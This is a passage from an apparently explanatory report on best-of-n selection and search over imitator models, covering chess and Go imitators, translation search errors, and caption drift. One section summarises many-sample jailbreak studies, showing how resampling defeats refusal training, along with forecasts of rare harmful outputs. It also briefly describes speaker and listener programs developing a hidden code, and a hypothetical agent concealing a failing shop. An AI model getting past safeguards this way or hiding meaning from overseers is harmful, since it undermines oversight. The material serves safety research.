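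The researchers trained a classifier built on BERT, a language model for analyzing text, to tell human replies from machine ones. Half the replies were human, so an accuracy of 50% would be no better than chance. When the prompt included only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model. Adding ten of the user's past replies and relevant earlier posts to the prompt typically lowered its accuracy by about ten percentage points. Base models were usually harder to detect than models trained to follow instructions, and the largest model was no harder to detect than the small ones.

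The researchers then applied best-of-20, in which each model wrote 20 replies to a post and a separate classifier picked the one it scored as most likely to be human. They trained this classifier on other users' replies, using measurable features such as word length, punctuation, sentiment and toxicity. The BERT classifier's accuracy on the chosen replies was typically 5 to 10 points lower than without selection, and more than 15 points lower for the Apertus model, but it stayed above 50% for every model.

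Selection therefore made the replies more human-like, as this selector was built to do. The gain depended on the candidates, because a selector cannot remove a flaw that they all share. Replies from the Qwen model improved little, probably because its 20 candidates were too similar.

The remaining gap is easier to detect across many replies from one account than in a single reply. If a classifier is right about 70% of the time on single replies and its mistakes are independent, a majority vote over 21 replies would be right about 97% of the time. Real mistakes about one account are probably correlated, which would make the vote less accurate.

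### Sounding human and meaning what a person meant

Pagan and colleagues also tried selecting replies by meaning. A program converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its content, then measured its cosine similarity to the reply the person had written. The score is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for unrelated texts. A deployed system could not use this selector because it needs the human reply in advance, but researchers can use it to learn what the pool of candidates contains.

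The table gives the median similarity to the real reply. The baseline is a single reply to the prompt with only a description of the user.

| Platform | Baseline | Closest in meaning of 20 | Most human-sounding of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| X | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

Selecting replies for meaning raised their similarity to the real reply by 42% to 68% but did not consistently make them harder to detect. Choosing the replies that sounded most human did make them harder to detect, but their meaning was further from the real reply than that of the baseline replies. The two selectors chose the same reply only about 5% to 10% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from random choices among 20 candidates.

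Pagan and colleagues conclude that human-likeness and accuracy of meaning are competing goals. The overlap between the selectors' choices supports a weaker conclusion, that the two qualities are nearly unrelated within a pool. If they conflicted, the selectors would agree less often than chance. The human-sounding replies were about as close in meaning as unselected replies to the same improved prompts, so the prompts seem to account for most of the loss in accuracy.

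If sounding human is unrelated to ranking well on meaning, that alone would explain why a pool rarely has one reply that is best at both. The most human-sounding of 20 replies would then fall, on average, in the middle of the ranking by meaning. Even so, about 81% of pools would contain at least one reply in the top five of both rankings, and a selector that scored both qualities could look for one. The study did not test this kind of selector, which in practice would need a substitute for the missing human reply.

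### Chess programs that predict people

A post can have many reasonable replies, so one person's reply is a rough standard for human-likeness. Board games offer a cleaner standard because millions of recorded games show which move a person chose from a short list of legal moves.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a family of nine chess imitators, each trained on 12 million online games between players in a narrow band of skill ratings. Maia's predicted move matched the human move 46% to 53% of the time for players in the range it was built for. Stockfish, a leading conventional chess engine, matched 33% to 41% of the time. Leela, which learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46% of the time.

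Weakening Stockfish by limiting how far ahead it searched did not make it more human-like. The strongest versions were still generally the best at predicting the moves of even fairly weak players. An engine can win as often as a 1,500-rated person while choosing quite different moves.

The match rate is a limited measure of human-likeness because it uses only the model's most likely move. If people choose one move 60% of the time and another 40%, a model that always predicts the first matches them 60% of the time, while a model that samples the two moves in human proportion matches them only 52% of the time. So a high match rate shows that a program predicts people's moves well, but not that it plays each move as often as people do.

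Always choosing the most likely move is a form of selection, and it can change how well an imitator plays. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the weakest Maia models appear to play better than the people they imitate when they stick mostly to likely moves. Each person makes odd mistakes of their own, and these are rarely the group's most likely move.

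### How much search is too much

Maia picks a move without looking ahead. Strong programs add tree search, which explores possible continuations and estimates who would win from the resulting positions. The search then selects for moves that lead to good positions. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small amount of search to Maia, it matched human moves less often, by 5 to 10 percentage points.

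Jacob and colleagues found that search can improve the match with human moves if it stays close to the imitator. Their search ran 50 simulations per move. In each one, it chose moves to explore based on their estimated value plus a bonus, which was larger for moves the imitator gave a higher probability. A constant, c, set the size of the bonus. With a very large c, the search reproduces the imitator's choices, and as c approaches zero, it chooses the move with the highest estimated value.

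This approximately maximizes expected value minus a penalty for diverging from the imitator. Suppose the imitator gives move A a probability of 70% and move B 30%, but the search rates B higher by 0.2 on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. With 50 simulations and c = 10, the formula lowers A's share only to about 67%. With c = 2, A gets 53% and B gets 47%. With c = 0.5, B gets 78%.

The table shows how often the program's top choice matched the human move as search grew stronger. The Go column uses an imitator that Jacob and colleagues trained on professional games. The last column gives the searching program's win rate against the 1900-level chess imitator without search.

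| c | Chess, rated 1100 | Chess, rated 1500 | Chess, rated 1900 | Go professionals | Win rate, chess 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 51.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% | 57.8% | |
| 10 | 51.2% | 52.7% | 53.6% | 58.1% | 72.2% |
| 5 | 51.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 58.3% | 79.5% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.3% | 58.5% | 88.0% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% | 58.1% | 92.2% |
| 0.5 | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% | 57.1% | 94.4% |

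Mild search raises the match rate in every column and strong search lowers it, while the win rate keeps rising as search gets stronger. For the 1900-level imitator, lowering c from 2 to 0.5 adds about six points to the win rate but turns a gain in human-likeness into a loss.

The turning point depends on the strength of the players being imitated. For players rated 1100, the match drops below the plain imitator's at c = 2, the setting that works best for players rated 1900. Stronger players plan further ahead, so a program that plans resembles them more. Longer thinking time seems to have a similar effect. For players rated 1900, the best setting improved the match by 0.8 points in three-minute games and by 2.2 points in much slower ones, though the estimates for slow games are less certain.

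Jacob and colleagues also measured the whole distribution of predicted moves, which comes closer to testing whether moves appear in human proportion. For players rated 1900, search with c = 2 gave the moves people actually played about 2% more probability than the imitator did, as a geometric average. With c = 0.5, it gave them about 8.5% less. Mild selection can therefore bring the proportions closer to human ones, because the imitator's proportions were slightly wrong and the search corrected them in the right direction.

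These averages give little information about very rare moves. The match rate counts a sensible alternative and an absurd blunder as one miss each, and a move that appears once in 10,000 positions can hardly change it.

### Thirty likely orders in Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues tested the support argument more directly in another experiment, using a version of Diplomacy without messages between players. In this game, seven players fight over a map of Europe, and all give orders to their armies and fleets at the same time. For each player, the program sampled up to 30 of the most likely sets of orders from an imitator of human players, then searched among them for a good strategy.

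Restricting the search to candidates that the imitator gave a fairly high probability was not enough to keep the program's behavior close to human behavior. When the search chose among them purely by expected results, it predicted human orders much less accurately than the imitator did.

Adding a penalty for diverging from the imitator recovered most or all of the lost accuracy. With a strong penalty, the program predicted human orders about as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of the imitator. With a much weaker penalty, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately.

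In this game, staying close to human behavior can help a player because the results depend on what six others do. Two earlier agents trained by reinforcement learning were much less human-like, predicting only 29.1% and 37.8% of human orders.

### When selection removes mistakes people would not make

Jacob and colleagues had tested their chess programs only against other programs. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) let people play against their imitator, Allie, which learned from 91 million online games. Even its estimates of who was winning came only from human games. Allie also predicted how long a person would think about each move and ran more search simulations when the predicted time was longer, averaging about 50 per move.

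Search raised Allie's overall match with human moves only from 55.7% to 55.9%, and the improvement appeared among players rated 2300 and above. But it made Allie much stronger. Against opponents rated about 2500, Allie performed like a 2136-rated player without search and like a 2528-rated player with it. With that gap, the stronger player would score roughly 90% against the weaker one.

Without search, Allie sometimes gave away pieces in ways that strong players do not. These were errors of imitation, like those of the block-stacking robot, and a selector that looked a few moves ahead could remove them. Here selection made the program more human-like by discarding moves that people would not make. However, the opponents knew they were playing a program, and Zhang and colleagues recommend a blind test.

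An imitation model that uses no search has since outperformed this use of search. Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) presented in *Chessformer*, matches 57.1% of human moves on the same test positions with less than a quarter of Allie's parameters.

Search still helps to predict the moves of the very best players. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) took the 16 moves that Maia-3 rated most likely and had a small network reorder them using Stockfish's evaluations. The network was trained to predict the human move, not to pick the move Stockfish rated highest. For players rated above 3000, the share of moves predicted correctly rose from 61.1% to 68.2%.

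To isolate the engine's contribution, Carlson trained pairs of networks that differed only in whether they received the evaluations. The evaluations reduced the prediction loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6% for those above 3000. In Go, the same method made almost no difference for amateurs but reduced the loss by about 2% for professionals.

The benefit came entirely from positions where the person played the engine's top move. For players rated above 2800, Carlson's full system predicted those moves 34.5% better than Maia-3 but was 3.8% worse when the person played a different move. A selector that can identify the best move predicts human behavior well only to the extent that people play that move too.

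Carlson also had to check that the human data came from humans. For players rated above 3000, between 76% and 98% of the raw data came from accounts that belonged to chess programs or that the site had flagged for breaking its rules. If Carlson had kept those accounts, the study would largely have measured resemblance to engines. Anyone who measures human-likeness in text faces a similar problem as more online writing comes from language models.

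### AlphaGo's move 37

Strong search can find moves that people would almost never make. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo won a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In the second game, which AlphaGo also won, its 37th move astonished expert commentators. AlphaGo's network trained to predict human moves estimated the chance of a person playing that move at about one in 10,000.

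Best-of-n would need about 30,000 draws from that network to have a 95% chance of including the move. Tree search can examine any legal move without having to sample it first, though it explores unlikely moves less at first. Its penalty for diverging from the imitator shrinks as it runs more simulations.

The formula from Jacob and colleagues shows how much the number of simulations can matter, although AlphaGo's search differed in detail. Suppose an imitator gives a move a probability of one in 10,000, and the move is better than the alternatives by 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. With c = 2, 50 simulations raise the probability only to about one in 3,000, and in practice such a short search would probably never try the move. A million simulations raise the probability to about 99%.

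Move 37 was legal, and experts could study afterwards why it worked, so it was not a tail error like the glitch letters. It was human-like in that any player could have placed the stone there, but people would very rarely do so. The selector had worked well, so a more accurate one would not have made AlphaGo play more like a person.

Averaging over the game could easily hide a move that the human imitator would play only one time in 10,000. Choosing that move with certainty adds about 9.2 nats of KL divergence, but if AlphaGo had sampled its other hundred or so moves directly from the imitator, the average would have been less than 0.1 nats per move.

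Players have since studied with programs stronger than AlphaGo, so the probability that a human would play a move like this one may have changed. Carlson found that search improved predictions about equally for professional games from 2014–15 and from 2025. This suggests that professionals' play already resembled search in some ways before they could learn from such programs.

### Captions that stay fluent but lose their use

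Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman had already studied a similar problem with language in *Multi-agent Communication Meets Natural Language* (2020). In their game, a speaker program describes a target image, and a listener program has to pick it out from others. Rewarding the pair for success can make their language drift from ordinary English.

The paper distinguishes three types of drift. In structural drift, sentences stop being grammatical. In semantic drift, words lose their normal connection to what is in the image. In pragmatic drift, a sentence can be fluent and true, but the two programs use it to convey a meaning that a person would not take from it.

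One of their methods kept a captioning model fixed, drew several captions from it and trained only how to choose among them. This largely protected against structural and semantic drift, since the captions still came from a model that had learned to describe images in English. Pragmatic drift could still occur when speaker and listener learned together.

Suppose both images show a red bus on a street, one in the rain and one in sunshine. The two programs could settle on "a red bus" for the rainy image and "a bus on a street" for the sunny one. Both captions are good English and true of both images, so a person would have to guess which image was meant, but the listener always picks the right one. A reader checking the captions one at a time would find nothing wrong, because the speaker departs from human language in how it chooses between them.

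This risk arises only if the selector learns together with whatever interprets its choices. A fixed selector trained on human judgments cannot develop a private code with a listener in this way. Pagan and colleagues used fixed selectors, and the selected replies also sounded human without meaning what the person had meant, but no two programs had developed a shared code.

### When the likeliest output is empty

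Selecting the output to which an imitator assigns the highest probability can give results that are far from human-like, even though those probabilities are meant to reflect what people typically do. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) introduced a way to find the single most likely translation under a neural model, which earlier methods could only approximate. For more than half of the sentences in a standard English-to-German set, the most likely translation was empty.

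A model's most probable translation can be empty because a long text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words. Suppose each word in the best 30-word translation has a probability of 75%. The whole translation then has a probability of about one in 5,600. If the probability of stopping before the first word is one in 2,000, the empty translation is nearly three times as likely as the best one. Yet about 1,999 of every 2,000 samples would contain some text, because the remaining probability is spread over a vast number of non-empty translations.

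Best-of-n with this selector would look safe with few draws. The empty translation wins whenever it appears, so the chance of getting one is only 1% with 20 draws but 63% with 2,000. No competent translator would submit an empty translation, so strong selection clearly finds a tail error here, even though the selector is the imitator itself.

Translation systems of the time avoided the problem largely by accident. They used beam search, which builds a translation word by word and keeps only a few of the most promising partial versions, so it usually missed the empty translation. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the models needed such search errors to work well. Setting a minimum length removed the empty outputs but not the models' preference for short ones.

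Perplexity, which is based on the average probability per token, does not reward brevity in the same way, but it can still be a poor way to choose among samples. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, studied chat models whose output carried a hidden statistical signal that identifies it as machine-written. The signal made answers less truthful and changed how often the models refused requests. Choosing the candidate with the lowest perplexity repaired this damage no better than choosing at random, but using a reward model to choose among two to four candidates largely repaired it. The study measured truthfulness, safety and helpfulness rather than human-likeness.

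Eikema and Aziz (2020) argued in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that the problem was searching for the single most likely translation, since a model's samples as a whole matched human translations much better. They favored choosing the translation most similar, on average, to the model's other samples. An empty translation scores badly under this rule, however probable it is, because it has nothing in common with the rest. The clustering method ModeX works on a similar principle. Like other methods that favor typical outputs, both would tend to pass over an excellent but unusual translation, such as one that replaces an English pun with a German one.

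## What many-sample attacks and rare-output forecasts show

An empty translation appears within a few thousand samples. Most data on rarer outputs come from safety researchers who try to make chat assistants misbehave. In a many-sample attack, someone sends a request that the assistant normally refuses, samples answers until one is harmful, and discards the rest.

A many-sample attack is best-of-n sampling in which the attacker scores a harmful answer 1 and any other answer 0. Stopping at the first success can take fewer samples, but the chance of success within n draws is the same as if the attacker drew all n answers and kept the best.

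For a given request, no selector returns harmful answers more often than this one, because it picks a harmful answer whenever the samples include one.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes the version closest to ordinary best-of-n. The researchers took 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark and drew 10,000 answers to each, keeping the wording the same and using no tricks to get around the model's training. A second model scored each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

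They tested five small, safety-trained assistants. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer. For the single answer, each model always took its most likely next token.

| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

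Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to about 5 of the 313 requests when sampled once per request, and to about 232 when sampled 10,000 times. Many of these harmful answers must have been rare. A harmful answer with a probability of about one in 14,000 per draw has an even chance of appearing within 10,000 draws. Even if all 10,000 answers to a request were harmless, the probability of a harmful one could still be as high as one in 3,300.

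Testing with few samples can also rank models wrongly. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples per request.

### Why success grows slowly

Hughes, Price and colleagues reported in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) that the success rate of many-sample attacks rises in a regular way with the number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues attribute the shape of this growth to differences between requests in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026).

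In their model, each request has its own fixed probability of success per attempt. These probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. When the number of attempts per request, N, is large, the share of requests on which the attacker succeeds at least once is approximately

1 − C·N<sup>−a</sup>,

where C is a constant that depends on a and b. The share of requests that still resist therefore shrinks as a power of N, and it shrinks slowly when a is small.

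Feng and colleagues tested their fitting procedure on simulated data with a = 0.4 and b = 4. The average probability of success on one attempt is a/(a + b), or about 9%. C is about 1.69, so the formula gives a success rate of about 73% with 100 attempts per request and 89% with 1,000.

If every request had the same 9% chance of success per attempt, the attacker would succeed on 99% of requests within 49 attempts each and on practically all of them within 100. With the mixed requests, reaching 99% takes about 370,000 attempts per request.

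The difference comes from the hard requests. With a = 0.4 and b = 4, about 30% of requests have less than a 1% chance of success per attempt, and about 12% have less than a one-in-1,000 chance. The easy requests succeed first, so the remaining ones are increasingly hard, and each further attempt on them is less likely to succeed. The average chance of success per attempt is one in 11 at the start, about one in 260 among requests that have failed 100 times, and about one in 2,500 among those that have failed 1,000 times.

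This slow growth appears across a collection of requests. For any single request, repeated draws still follow the formula for one fixed probability. If the shop's error rate varies in the same way across kinds of complaint, and its selector favors the errors, then going from 100 drafts to 1,000 will add failures mainly on complaints that had seemed safe.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues used their formula to predict the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts per request from the results of the first 100. They tested every combination of three attack methods, two assistants (Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges on 159 harmful requests. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

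The simpler method treats the success rate observed for each request as exact. This fails for requests with no successes so far, because the method predicts that they will never have one. If each attempt at a request has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, there is a 90% chance that the first 100 attempts all fail, but a 63% chance that at least one of the first 1,000 succeeds. A developer makes the same mistake by assuming that an error is impossible because it has not appeared in testing.

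The better method starts from the share of requests for which all 100 attempts failed and shrinks it according to the power law. If that share is 30% and a is 0.4, it should fall to about 12% after 1,000 attempts. In one case, the attacker succeeded on 92.6% of requests within 1,000 attempts. The simpler method had predicted 77.2%, and the power law 89.4%.

The ranking of attacks can also change as N grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. By 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of requests and the other on 75%. Comparing attacks or models on a single attempt per request can therefore be a poor guide to how they compare under strong selection.

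The Beta model gives every request some chance of success, so it implies that every request will succeed with enough attempts. Feng and colleagues point out that some requests may never succeed, for example because a filter blocks the answer, and give a version of the formula that levels off below 100%. A hundred attempts can't show which version is right, since a request that can never succeed looks the same as one with a one-in-a-million chance. The fitted values of a and b apply only to the requests, attack, model and judge tested.

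### Forecasting the worst request

A deployed assistant receives far more requests than its developer can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast the risk from the worst of these requests. They define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that a single output sampled in response shows a given behavior. This is the e of the amplification bound, measured separately for each request.

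Suppose a developer measures the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 requests and finds that the top 1% are all above one in a million and the top 0.1% are above one in 10,000. These two thresholds roughly estimate the highest probability to expect among 100 requests and among 1,000. The researchers found that the logarithm of this highest probability tends to shrink in magnitude by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Here the base-10 logarithm goes from −6 to −4, a factor of two-thirds. Another tenfold increase brings it to about −2.7, so the highest elicitation probability should be about one in 460 among 10,000 requests, and about one in 60 among 100,000.

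The pattern has a basis in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For many distributions, the largest of a large number of samples follows one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues transform the probabilities by taking logarithms twice, then assume one of the three, the Gumbel distribution. They fit a straight line to the ten highest values in the test set and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

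They tested this on questions about 19 hazardous substances, with a model writing 100,000 requests for each. For most of the tests, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence directly from the model's token probabilities, without drawing samples. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were.

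A factor of ten is a wide margin, but fitting a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities, instead of a line to the highest ones, gave worse forecasts. As with selectors, a method that described typical cases well predicted the extremes poorly. The bell-curve forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 250, compared with about 50 for the extreme-value method, and they underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34%.

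The tests used four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. Including base models makes the study more relevant to imitators than most work on attacks. But the main results combine all four models, so they don't show whether the forecasts work as well for base models as for assistants.

In a smaller test, the researchers drew between 100 and 500 answers to each of 10,000 requests to Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any answer that contained a key piece of information. The highest probabilities again often followed the expected pattern, but with more noise. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst request would produce such answers more than half the time.

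Jones and colleagues study one draw for each of many requests, whereas best-of-n makes many draws for one request. The risks from many requests and many draws compound. If the worst of 100,000 complaints has a one-in-60 chance of producing a bad letter in a single draft, best-of-20 could send a bad letter for that complaint up to 29% of the time. An average error rate over all complaints would hide this. The risk over a whole deployment can also be high even when no single request is especially dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

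### How much the wording matters

These forecasts assume that future requests resemble those in the test. Angell and colleagues found that small differences in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. They had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective, and estimated that probability for each version.

Rewording often changed the probability by several powers of ten. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst of the 25 rewordings. A selector would need at least nearly 200,000 draws to match that increase. Trying 25 phrasings and keeping the most effective one is also best-of-n, applied to requests instead of answers.

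The researchers then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst probabilities among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the requests at random, so both groups probably contained rewordings of the same questions. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the method works on new wordings than that it works on new subjects.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

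Sampling is impractical for finding the e in the amplification bound when errors are as rare as one in a billion. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for ways to estimate such probabilities with less computation.

The researchers used three very small language models trained only to predict web text and code, so the models were pure imitators. But the randomness was in the input. The researchers fed the models random strings of tokens, such as fragments of Spanish or computer code, and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction for the next token. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, then chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for plain sampling to find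 most of these events even once.

Importance sampling was more successful. It draws samples from a different distribution in which the event is common, then corrects for the change. Suppose the shop alters its imitator so that 10% of drafts promise a monthly lamp, and the original imitator is 100,000 times less likely to write each of those drafts. A thousand drafts from the altered version would contain about 100 such promises. Counting each as 1/100,000 of a promise gives 0.001 per thousand drafts, or one in a million, which is the original rate.

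The other approach examines the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. Wu and Hilton's best method of this type splits each set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns about 65,000 real samples into more than four billion artificial ones. The method assumes the two parts vary independently, which is only roughly true, and its estimates were less accurate than those from importance sampling.

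Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation-based methods because importance sampling must find actual examples of the event, which is sometimes impossible. For example, it is infeasible to find an input that makes a secure hash function produce a chosen output, but we can calculate the probability of that output by treating the outputs as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and inputs and found that this difficulty was common. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and gave an estimate of exactly zero.

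Their own method works in stages. It first finds activations that bring the chosen token somewhat closer to being the top prediction, then searches among those for activations that bring it closer still. If each of nine stages has a probability of one in ten, the chosen token has a one-in-a-billion chance of becoming the top prediction, but each stage only requires finding a one-in-ten event.

When overestimates and underestimates counted roughly equally, the staged method was more accurate than Wu and Hilton's older activation method on two of the three models and about equal on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method did better because its estimates tended to be too high. Someone relying on an estimate of e to justify a large number of draws has reason to prefer that bias.

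### Estimates for a fixed request

For best-of-n, the relevant probability is that of a harmful answer when the same request is sampled repeatedly. Angell and colleagues estimated it by importance sampling from an unsafe version of each assistant, made by adding a fixed adjustment to the model's activations so that harmful answers became more common. The estimates were close to those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

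Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, reached much rarer outputs by repeatedly retraining a copy of the model to make a chosen event more common. A penalty keeps the copy from drifting too far from the original. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion parameters, using more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could check independently.

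The tests that were easiest to verify estimated the probability that particular tokens would appear. When that probability was between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting training. Once the copy of GPT-2 was trained, estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of runs. That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion error from a one-in-a-million error, which require very different limits on n.

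The main danger is that the altered model finds only some of the ways an error can occur. Suppose half of the imitator's promises of monthly lamps appear in ordinary letters and half in letters written in verse. An altered model that makes the promise only in ordinary letters would give an estimate about half the true size. Yang and colleagues warn that the samples cannot show whether the altered model has missed some of the ways the event can occur.

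All these methods also require someone to define the event in advance. The shop could estimate the probability that a letter promises monthly lamps, but only after somebody had thought of that error. To estimate the total probability of letters no clerk would write, the shop would need a reliable automatic test of whether a person might have written a given letter, and none of these studies provides one.

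### Whether the tail is non-human

Attack studies are strong evidence that a model shouldn't be judged by a few samples, but much weaker evidence that selecting among an imitator's samples makes it behave unlike people.

Most of the models in these studies are assistants trained to refuse harmful requests. Their harmful answers may be rare because of that training, not because people rarely write such things, and the base model may have given the same answers more often. Con artists often write fraudulent letters, so an attacker who finally gets an assistant to write one may have recovered part of the original imitation of human text. In that case, selection has moved the assistant closer to some human behavior.

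None of the attack studies measures whether the outputs resemble what a person would write, because their judges score outputs for harm. A list of dangerous instructions and a page of threatening gibberish could both count as successes, although only the instructions are likely to come from a person.

In many of the experiments, the requests vary too. Feng and colleagues treat each attempt as a fresh draw of the attack's wording, the assistant's answer and the judge's verdict. A success on the thousandth attempt may come from an unusually effective wording that often draws harmful answers, so it doesn't show that the assistant would have produced the answer if the attacker had repeated one wording a thousand times. Jones and colleagues, and Wu and Hilton, also mainly study differences between inputs.

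The 10,000-sample experiment avoids this problem by keeping the request fixed. It shows that drawing many answers reaches parts of the distribution that a single answer almost never does, as the theory predicts. But all five of its models had safety training, so it doesn't show what is in the tail of a pure imitator's distribution.

The experiments on pure imitators have a different gap, since they don't test whether rare outputs are human-like. Wu and Hilton's models predict rare tokens after random strings that no person would write, so there is no human behavior to compare them with. Yang and colleagues use a base model, GPT-2 Small, and vary only its outputs, but they chose events whose probabilities they could verify, not events that people would never produce. An output with a probability of one in a billion can still be human-like, because almost any particular long letter is at least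 that improbable.

These studies therefore show that selection can reach an imitator's rare outputs, but they don't show that those outputs are non-human. Evidence for that has to come from other findings, such as small models giving too much probability to ill-formed sentences.

### Judges that change their minds

Some successes may also be mistakes by the judge. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested how stable reported success rates are, using four attack methods, five assistants and two judges. An attack normally counts as successful if the judge gives one verdict of "harmful". When the researchers required ten out of ten verdicts to be "harmful", success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, and for one attack the rate fell from 96% to 80%.

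The cause was randomness in the judge. When the judge was set to give its most likely verdict every time, requiring ten verdicts made no difference. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same under the stricter rule, so comparisons between attacks may be more reliable than the rates themselves. Some results come from only ten requests, so one changed verdict moves the rate by ten percentage points. A judge without randomness may also repeat the same mistake each time.

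Drawing more answers makes a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, then 10,000 answers to a request have a 63% chance of including at least one false alarm, even if the model never produces anything harmful. The attacker's selector then picks the judge's mistakes, just as the shop's selector can pick letters it has overrated.

Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can make mistakes, but their results limit how much false alarms could explain. Olmo-3-7B had at least one flagged answer on only 17.9% of requests. If the judge were equally likely to wrongly flag any answer from any model, its false alarm rate could be at most about one in 50,000, which is too low to produce the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B on its own. But the judge may make more mistakes on a model that often gives borderline answers. A person who read the flagged answers could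 count the false alarms and note which of the remaining flagged answers a human might have written.

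## What happens when selection is repeated

The amplification limit of n applies to a single selection. When a system selects repeatedly, the limits multiply. Many systems do this, either at every step of a task or over rounds of training in which the samples selected in one round help train the model for the next.

### Choosing at every step

Suppose the shop's imitator writes a letter of twenty sentences. The shop can draw four complete letters and keep the best, or it can draw four candidates for the first sentence, keep the best, draw four candidates for the next, and so on. Both methods generate eighty sentences. Choosing among complete letters makes any letter at most 4 times as likely as it would be without selection. Choosing sentence by sentence applies that limit to each sentence, given the sentences before it. A letter's probability is the product of these sentence probabilities,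 so the whole letter can become at most 4<sup>20</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, times as likely. In general, choosing the best of n at each of T steps makes any output at most n<sup>T</sup> times as likely.

KL divergence also adds up across the steps. By the usual formula, each choice among four candidates contributes up to 0.64 nats, so twenty choices contribute up to 12.7 nats, about as much as choosing once from a million complete letters.

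Suppose clerks apologize in 25% of their sentences, whatever came before, and the imitator matches them. About one 20-sentence letter in 34,000 then contains fourteen or more apologies. If a selector that prefers apologies chooses each sentence from four candidates, it gets an apology 68% of the time, and 54% of the finished letters contain fourteen or more. Choosing once among four complete letters would raise the chance of such a letter to at most one in 8,500. Repeated selection can therefore often produce letters that clerks would almost never write, even when every sentence is of a kind they commonly write.

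Ordinary actions can combine in the same way. A shopkeeper may occasionally pay a supplier late, borrow against stock or move money between accounts. Suppose software samples a few of the shopkeeper's likely actions every day and carries out the one that leaves the most cash in the bank that evening. Over many days, it could keep doing all three, which can hide that a shop is failing. The shopkeeper might never carry out such a plan, despite sometimes taking each of the actions in it.

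Stepwise selection raises the chance of a single bizarre act much less. Suppose each candidate sentence has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being a glitch. If each sentence of a twenty-sentence letter is chosen from four candidates, there are 80 candidates in all, so the letter has at most an 80-in-a-million chance of containing a glitch. The trillionfold increase applies only to sequences in which the selector favors an unlikely choice at every step.

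### Limiting the whole sequence

One extension of the quantilizer replaces the limit on each choice with a limit on the resulting pattern of behavior. It models a task as a finite set of states, with known rules for how actions lead from one state to another. Each state has a known reward and may also have a hidden cost. The method compares the share of time a policy spends in each state with the share a person would spend there, counting earlier steps more heavily. It chooses the policy that maximizes expected reward minus a penalty proportional to the largest ratio of the policy's share to the person's.

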